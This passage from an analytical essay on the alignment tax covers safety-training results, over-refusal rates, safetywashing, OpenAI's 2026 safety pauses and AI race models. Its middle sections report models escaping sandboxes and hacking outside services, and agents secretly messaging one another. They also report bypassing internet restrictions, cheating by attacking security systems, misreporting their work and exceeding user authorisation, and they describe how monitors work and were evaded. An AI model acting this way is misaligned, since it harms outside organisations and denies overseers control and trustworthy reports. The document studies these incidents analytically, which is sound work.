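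Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. After a short warm-up on 100 prompts, they rewarded the model for assessing whether a request was harmful, keeping its reasoning and answer free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and offering something useful when it refused. They also mixed in maths, code and general problems so that the model would keep practising them.

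They also adjusted the training steps themselves. Let s be the change to the parameters that would improve safety and r the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

which removes only the part of s that works against r. For example, if r is (0, 2) and s is (3, −1), then s′ is (3, 0). The safety step keeps its effect on the first parameter and gives up its effect on the second. (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a similar projection.) For small enough steps, the safety training then can't reduce the reasoning reward on the problems in the training mix. The averages hardly moved:

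| Model size | General skills before | General skills after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

Sun and colleagues report an original safety score of 65.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the eight underlying scores average 60.8. The 671-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

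These averages hide some losses. The 7-billion model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, even though its training included code. The 14-billion model solved one more of the 30 competition maths problems than the original did, and without that problem its overall score would have fallen. The comparison is also a little unfair to the original models, because they did not get the extra reasoning practice. A developer who gave a model that practice but skipped the safety training might get higher scores than either version.

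Still, none of these results resembles the collapse of 2025. Even when Sun and colleagues removed the projection or the mixed-in problems, the 7-billion-parameter model lost only two or three points on the maths test. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from training the model on its own answers.

### How much of the loss is inherent

In principle, a safety requirement can't raise the best achievable score, because a developer free to choose any set of parameters could choose the safe set if it scored highest. So the alignment tax can't be negative when measured against the best possible unaligned model. But developers never find the best possible model, and even by this measure the tax could be too small for any benchmark to detect.

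The experiments suggest that most of the large losses came from crude methods. When s1.1-7B reworded the DirectRefusal examples, its performance loss shrank by three-quarters, so most of that loss was due to the original wording. Developers can also start alignment training earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding synthetic alignment data to the pre-training mix improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but doesn't justify assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

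Reinforcement learning does not always preserve performance, however. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that several reinforcement learning methods made models that handle both images and text safer but far less helpful. One method's helpfulness score fell to about 25% on a standard test. Performance dropped on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning but was mostly unaffected on simple questions about pictures. The paper's own method did better on both safety and helpfulness, which again suggests that the loss depends on the technique. But a developer has to find the right technique for each new kind of model.

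Over-refusal has been harder to remove. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. After safety training it refused 47.7% of them, or 22.3% if the training data also included harmless examples of this kind. The version trained with those examples scored slightly lower on safety, at 96.1 instead of 99.0.

Some of this is probably inherent. Suppose 1,000 people ask in identical words how a certain poison works, and ten of them want to use it. The model has to treat them all alike, so it either refuses 990 nurses, students and novelists or helps ten would-be poisoners. Better training can't enable the model to tell them apart, although information from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user works in a hospital, might. As a commercial example, Leike points out that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 image generator launched with strict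 safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses, and that competitors with fewer restrictions became more popular, although they differed in other ways too.

For a careful project that wants to build a powerful system first, a model that refuses a question about poison is a minor problem. The project can keep an unrestricted version for its own researchers, or accept that the public version is less useful. Lost reasoning ability would matter much more, since the project might need it for the next stage of research. Better methods have reduced this part of the alignment tax the most.

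### When alignment makes a better product

InstructGPT shows that alignment work can earn back its cost. People sometimes call such work an alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects both to help align advanced AI and to raise its profits within about a year. Tools for inspecting a network's internal workings could be another example, if customers will pay to know why a model made a decision. So could a research assistant that breaks questions into small steps people can check, because scientists need accurate answers and will choose the product that provides them.

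Companies need little persuading to do this kind of work, but they have to know about it first. Start-ups tend to search for improvements that pay off within months, and a company that finds a profitable safety technique has a reason to keep it secret. Governments can also create windfalls. Once the law requires a certain test, for instance, a company that can pass it cheaply has an advantage.

If alignment work is profitable, a careless rival will do it too, so a careful project doesn't need a lead to make time for it. In the best case, all the important alignment work would be profitable, and the argument for a lead would fail at its first step.

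However, a windfall can also bring powerful systems closer. Suppose that these systems are 72 months away and that the unprofitable part of alignment research needs another 60 months. If a new training method makes chatbots so popular that investment cuts the wait to 50 months, the research will finish ten months late, even though every chatbot on the market behaves better than before. It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the method.

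It also matters which behaviors alignment training improves. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, and produced less toxic text when they asked it to be respectful. When they asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made it better at doing what people ask, which customers value whether or not the request is good.

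### Safety scores that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They first gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

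They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
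| MT-Bench | Gives answers people like in conversation | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So a developer could raise its scores on the first three benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are open to it. They recommend that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve.

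The correlations don't show that alignment research is really capability research, as some people conclude, because they compare different models with one another. InstructGPT scored better for truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size and with the same pre-training, so model size can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues would reply that researchers often start with careful comparisons like this and abandon them once a benchmark becomes popular. They are probably right about the incentives, but this is more a reason to distrust a company's claims than to think that the work itself speeds up AI.

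The negative correlations matter at least as much here. Among the models available in 2024, the more capable ones agreed with users too readily and knew more about weapons. Making models more capable won't correct these problems, so they need separate work. Ordinary chat training even worsened calibration, a property that safety researchers want. The chat models' stated confidence was a poorer guide to how often they were right than the base models' was, and their average calibration error was 11.5% larger.

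### Refusals and systems more capable than people

Nearly all of the recent figures on the safety tax come from teaching models to refuse. This task is convenient for researchers because people already know the right answer. Anyone can see that a model shouldn't explain how to make nerve gas, and anyone can write the refusal. Some of the test questions are less serious. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful question is a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still answered, but gave the wrong word.

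Models also need very little training to refuse harmful requests. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The model could evidently already recognise harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. But after the ten examples it also refused between 48% and 70% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* describes the "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some alignment training changes behaviour such as refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence for this in particular models, but no evidence that all alignment training is superficial.

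If a system more capable than its developers designs a new drug or writes a million lines of code, people may be unable to tell whether the work is good, so they can't write the correct answer for it to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but argued that working on real models quickly shows what works and forces alignment research to keep pace. Leike expects current techniques to stop working at some point and thinks developers will then need other AI systems to help people judge a model's answers.

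Refusal training can still affect what a model learns later. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested models that could earn reward by behaving harmfully. Two base models with about seven billion parameters learned to do so, while safety-trained chat models of the same size mostly did not. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and safety training had made the harmful behaviour too rare to be reinforced. In environments designed differently, though, safety training could have the opposite effect.

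Refusals are also a poor test of safety for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or deleting files. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a safe agent has to do its task, stay within the authority its user gave it, and resist attempts by others to take control of it. A score based on refusing or complying doesn't measure whether the agent stayed within its authority. An agent asked to tidy a folder would pass even if it deleted files it only had permission to read, because the request was harmless and it complied. The paper also cites an account-deletion case in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the model it was trained from.

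A low alignment tax for refusals is weak evidence that the tax would be low for a much more capable system. The results on forgetting are more likely to carry over, because any further training can cause forgetting, and a developer who has learned to add one behaviour without damaging others can probably use the same methods to add a more important one. But the training itself is already quick. Huang and colleagues needed about ten minutes on eight chips for DirectRefusal, whereas the whole InstructGPT pipeline took about nine months. With a system whose work people can't judge, most of the time would probably go into finding out what to train it to do and whether the training had worked.

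## How much time safety work has added at AI companies

Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI took about nine months to put GPT-3 through its first alignment pipeline, and could later produce "a pretty good model" in three months. He also guesses that the pipeline cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3, but that figure doesn't measure delay.

The time fell because OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code. The first time, its staff had to write the training software, hire and manage the people who rated answers, and debug every step. If a repeat takes three months, roughly six of the original nine months went into work that a company mostly has to do only once.

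An extra nine months would meet Yudkowsky's 2017 threshold of 50% extra time if the unaligned model took 18 months or less to build, and an extra three months would meet it if the model took six months or less. But a careless rival would have done much of the same work to please its customers, so the gap between a careful company and a careless one was probably much smaller than nine months.

Leike didn't expect the delay to keep shrinking, because practice helps only while the next model needs the same techniques. He expected AI-assisted evaluation to replace those techniques eventually, and the infrastructure for doing such evaluation well was unfinished. On this view, the delay shrinks while a method works, then jumps when a company has to replace it.

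### Months of testing, then days

Companies also test models before releasing them. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cites a Financial Times report that safety testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with new models by April 2025.

Better tools may explain some of this fall, since OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. But one tester called the new schedule reckless, and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, the delay shrank partly because OpenAI was doing less testing. The six months may also overstate how long testing delayed GPT-4, because OpenAI could improve the model and prepare the product during that time.

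OpenAI was more patient with a release it couldn't undo. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for the second time. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report, says that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, explained the delay by saying the model couldn't be taken back once it was out. OpenAI wanted more safety checks, so he set no new date, and the model came out the following month. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that irreversible failures make developers slower, although the delay lasted only weeks.

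### The July incident and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause that followed as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether that work could safely resume. Some of it needed further changes first.

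On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and product work. The company used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of its training.

On 7 August, OpenAI had also decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Work on Astra now required the strictest security. Safety and alignment research moved first to environments that met the new standard, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move.

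OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The run was one of several large ones for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

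Astra itself also came out late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it on very hard hacking tasks where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol.

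Astra was available by 11 September, no more than five weeks after the decision to delay it. The delay may have been shorter than that, because Axios couldn't establish when OpenAI had originally planned to release the model, or longer if the July incident had already set the work back.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

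Some of the delay came from adding safeguards that OpenAI had not built earlier. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training runs that involved tools. Its agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without its knowledge, and the head of Hugging Face said that paying close attention to agents' logs was basic practice. If OpenAI had built the monitoring and isolation alongside its capability work, it might not have needed to stop for two weeks. The pause is therefore better evidence of the delay caused by adding safeguards late than of how much time they take once in place.

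In a smaller case from the same month, OpenAI suspended staff access to a model that could work on its own for long periods, after the model took actions nobody had authorised. The company then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be minor, so OpenAI partly restored access.

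### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this much less serious than some earlier incidents, but it was the first since the company strengthened its security. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

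This pause was shorter than the summer pause but broader, since evaluations and smaller training runs had continued during the summer one. If the large run that had restarted on 28 August was still going, it presumably stopped again. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had already penalised what it did.

OpenAI decided to resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. Teams of AI agents did much of the red-teaming, so some of the company's strongest models were in use during the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents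 found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's agents had found no way onto the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. This is a weaker result than showing that escape was impossible, and it depends on people responding when a monitor raises an alarm. In the September incident, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert. Under the rules from August, they should have paused it within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false.

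### Training without the live internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet until it considers its safeguards adequate. The models instead use an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages, with browsers and other tools that have no outside connection. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the company thinks neither training nor most testing needs the real internet.

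Part of this system was already in place in September, when the agent escaped. After July, OpenAI had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for services such as logging and identity checks. Its red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard.

Disconnecting a model from the internet can take a lot of work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer on the difficulty: training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments that need protecting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted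 that the gain in security would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

OpenAI seems to have avoided the move to Iowa by giving its models an offline substitute for the internet. Like the software for the first alignment pipeline, this substitute takes a lot of work once and much less for each later model, though someone has to keep it current. The red-teaming is ongoing work. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power for it and made it part of its safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

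### A finished model that failed its tests

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

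This comes closer than either pause to what Leike meant by a time-to-deployment tax, because the model had been through training and wasn't aligned enough to release. Much of the work was still usable, however. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. The company would then have to repeat a later stage of development, but not pre-training.

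The previous Astra had come out less than a month before, and thezvi thought OpenAI could easily skip a version. Altman described the decision to hold the model back as normal business, because users wouldn't have liked it. If he is right, even a company with no interest in safety might have done the same, and little of the delay would count towards the gap between careful and careless developers. His explanation is plausible for a model that misreports its own work, but it is less clear that customers would have rejected one that was slightly too eager to finish a task.

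By November OpenAI was treating slower releases as routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review comes between two stages, so it adds serial time.

### Other developers

Evidence from other companies is thin. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving some models to selected partners first and releasing some more slowly, but neither had stopped work altogether. According to InfoCom, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own rule. Neither report gives the length of any delay at Anthropic.

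Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. If so, a company that does its safety work early can avoid a later pause, and comparing OpenAI's pauses with no pause at all would exaggerate how much time safety has to take. But every major AI company had reported security incidents by then, and Anthropic was among those that disclosed unsanctioned actions by their models on other organisations' systems. A company that didn't pause may have had better safeguards or a higher tolerance for incidents.

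### Costs that more chips can cover

OpenAI estimates that one of its new safeguards adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

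The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its computing the company monitors. With a 20% overhead on monitored work, a project with a monitored share of m needs 0.2 × m more compute, so monitoring half of the work adds 10%. The developer can finish on time by getting 10% more chips. Otherwise, the project takes about 10% longer. For monitoring alone to add 50% to the schedule, with half the work monitored and no extra chips, the overhead would have to be 100%, or one monitoring chip for every chip doing monitored work.

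Extra chips aren't always available. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in this position has to take the chips for monitoring from its research or its customers. Taking them from customers lowers revenue but doesn't delay research, so a company whose main goal is to finish first would probably do that.

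Doubling the number of chips doesn't halve an 11-day pause if researchers are waiting for engineers to understand and repair a flaw, but more computing power can still help a little. OpenAI used a great deal of it to search for flaws with AI agents, which was presumably quicker than relying on people alone. After the pause, extra chips can also run the delayed experiments side by side, though each one still starts 11 days late.

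### From pauses to a percentage

The pauses differ in scope, so adding their lengths doesn't give the delay to OpenAI as a whole. It makes more sense to measure the delay to individual projects. A training project that both pauses stopped in full lost 25 days. The largest run lost more. Its hold began after the July incident, so no earlier than 1 July, and ended on 28 August, so it lasted at most 58 days. If the September pause then stopped the same work for another 11 days, the total is at most 69 days.

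These totals can be compared with the days on which work could go ahead, either in July to September or in a whole year with no other stoppages:

| Work affected | Days lost | Extra time, July to September | Extra time, whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that both pauses stopped | 25 | 37% | 7% |
| The largest run, at most | 69 | 300% | 23% |

To reach 50%, a project would have to stop for a third of the period, which is about 31 days in the quarter or 122 in the year. Over the year, both figures are well below Yudkowsky's threshold. Over the quarter, the first approaches it and the second could be far above it. If OpenAI only had to replace weak security once, in the summer of 2026, the yearly figures are the better guide and will shrink as more time passes. If each generation of models breaks the safeguards built for the previous one, the quarterly figures are closer to what a careful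 project should plan for. The September incident came only weeks after the first round of repairs, which is some reason to worry that safeguards will keep failing this way.

A lost day also doesn't necessarily delay a project by a day. If a project was waiting for a new data centre anyway, two weeks without training may not have delayed it. But researchers whose jobs waited in a queue for the new environments could have lost more than two weeks. The table also leaves out the slower pace of ordinary work under stricter rules, and the alignment training that OpenAI doesn't call a pause.

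Nobody can observe how much time OpenAI would have saved overall by ignoring the July incident and carrying on. It would have saved several weeks at first, but it might have lost them later to another breach or to the courts. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. A careless developer can therefore also end up pausing, on worse terms than it would have chosen.

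OpenAI may be much less careful than the project Yudkowsky had in mind. Most of its new measures contain and watch models whose behaviour it doesn't fully trust, and it says it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. It also says safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. thezvi welcomed its list of planned safeguards but doubted that even all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. If he is right, making such a system safe would probably take longer than the time OpenAI lost in 2026.

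OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That could make the next pause much shorter, because stronger models would also find the flaws faster. But if a model reported no flaws while its own alignment was still in doubt, the company would have to decide how far to trust the report, and checking it would take time.

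## How competition cuts into safety

OpenAI lost weeks of training to its pauses in 2026, but it fell behind only if other companies kept working. A developer with no rivals can treat the drawbacks of safety measures as one expense among others. Competition adds the risk that those drawbacks will drive away customers or let a less careful developer finish first.

### Losing customers

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes the commercial version. If several companies have roughly equally capable base models and one loses some performance by aligning its model, customers who care about the affected ability have a reason to move to a company that skipped the alignment work. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, especially when customers' own software sends requests to the model, because they can then easily switch companies.

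A company with no rivals might charge $100 for a job that costs it $60 in computing. A 10% safety tax raises the cost to $66, so its profit falls from $40 to $34. If a rival offers the same service without the tax, competition pushes the price towards $60. At that price, the careful company loses $6 on every job. A technical lead can offset the tax. If the careful company's model costs $51 per job before the tax, it costs about $56 afterwards, so the company can still undercut its rival.

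A monopolist also has reasons to avoid the alignment tax. Customers will pay less for a weaker model, and every day of delay costs revenue from people who would have bought the unaligned version. But the monopolist gives up only part of its profit, while a company with rivals may lose its business.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first AI matters. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team that adds safety needs an equal gain in capability to keep the same score. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

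Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still finish first by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success times the value the follower places on it. The follower therefore holds back as long as

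s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can hold safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can keep safety at 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5, and doubling the lead to 0.4 would have the same effect.

In this model, speed only helps the leader win, so without a rival it would choose total safety. With a rival, being slightly too careful makes disaster more likely. Suppose the leader in the first example raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.3. The follower now expects a payoff of about 0.1 from undercutting and only 0.06 from holding back, so it undercuts and wins with safety just below 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to about 90%.

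### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is 1, the best team leads the runner-up by an average of a third if there are two teams, but only a sixth if there are five. A shorter lead means less safety, so extra teams increase the danger when capabilities are public.

They also considered teams that know less. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If nobody knows anything, not even their own capability, every team chooses µ/(en). In both cases the limit is 1. With µ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

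| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team in that position settles on a compromise between safety and speed, while a leader that knows its rival is right behind it has to abandon nearly all precautions. The effect of adding teams varies. It can reduce the danger when capability matters far more than cutting corners (a high µ) and teams know only their own strength, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

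In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Total risk also rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

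The result about information is less robust. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that a country may neglect safety because it overestimates its rival, and may give up the race if it learns that it is far behind. In that model, public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small advantage makes victory nearly certain. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that even the smallest advantage is decisive.

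Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing how its system works. A company can publish its test scores without revealing its methods, so neither result is an argument for or against keeping methods secret.

### Reckless followers

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always wins, and the follower matters only as a threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which the follower can win. Two states compete over several rounds to deploy a dangerous technology. In each round they can use the most powerful version they know how to build, use a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. If they wait, they may learn more and be able to deploy the same version more safely.

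According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lead makes the race safer if enmity is moderate or the follower isn't very capable, because the follower then doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it uses the technology even while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In one example, the basic version of the technology has an 11% chance of causing a disaster when a state has only just learned to build it, and a 1% chance when the state has moved one level further. A follower that catches up can therefore deploy the same version more safely.

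Keeping a careful project moderately ahead of a hostile and capable rival could provoke the recklessness that the lead was supposed to guard against. A much longer lead might still work, because a follower with almost no chance of winning has little reason to take risks.

The model also implies that safety research can increase the total risk. In another example, with low enmity, the two states avoid using their most powerful version of the technology before they have mastered it if each use has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, they always use it. Research that lowers the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk. Further improvements would reduce the risk again, since the states would already be using the technology.

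There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

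The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly robust, but the effect of being behind was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setbacks hit only the player who took the risks, so the game can't show how people would treat a disaster shared with their rivals.

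### When a small advantage backfires

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at advantages in computing power. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

where A is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly extra compute improves safety, and θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the company does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. Performance itself grows as a power, β, of the compute spent on it. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a weaker company can still win.

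Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a company doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 16%, because its more powerful system is harder to make safe and the extra safety work isn't enough to compensate.

This helps explain why a modest subsidy for one company can reduce overall safety. If the subsidy is large enough, though, the chance of disaster approaches zero, because the other companies can barely compete and the leader can spend heavily on safety and still win. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by calculating the model's results for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

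In this model, giving the advantage to the more careful company is reliably the better choice only if that company thinks safety is much harder than its rival does, and if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If one company just thinks a disaster would be worse, it is often better to subsidise the other one. The careful company won't cut many corners anyway, while a reckless company with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut them. Both companies in the model want to win, so the result doesn't apply to a project that cares only about safety.

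### Is there one winner and one prize?

In the race models described so far, most of the pressure comes from the reward for finishing first. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn its technological lead into a decisive advantage. If not, the reward looks more like the ones listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such as market share, talent, data and influence over industry standards. A company that comes second can usually get some of these.

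*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the size of the prize, W, vary. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity. The paper sets the safety of a country that races at 0.85. Suppose two countries are equally matched, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and a country that races while the other pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an expected value of 1 − W/2. Racing alone is worth 0.85, so it is the better choice only if W is above 0.3.

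If the other country is already racing, however, pausing is worth 0.85 × (1 − W) and racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − W/2), so racing is better whenever there is any prize. With W = 0.2, mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

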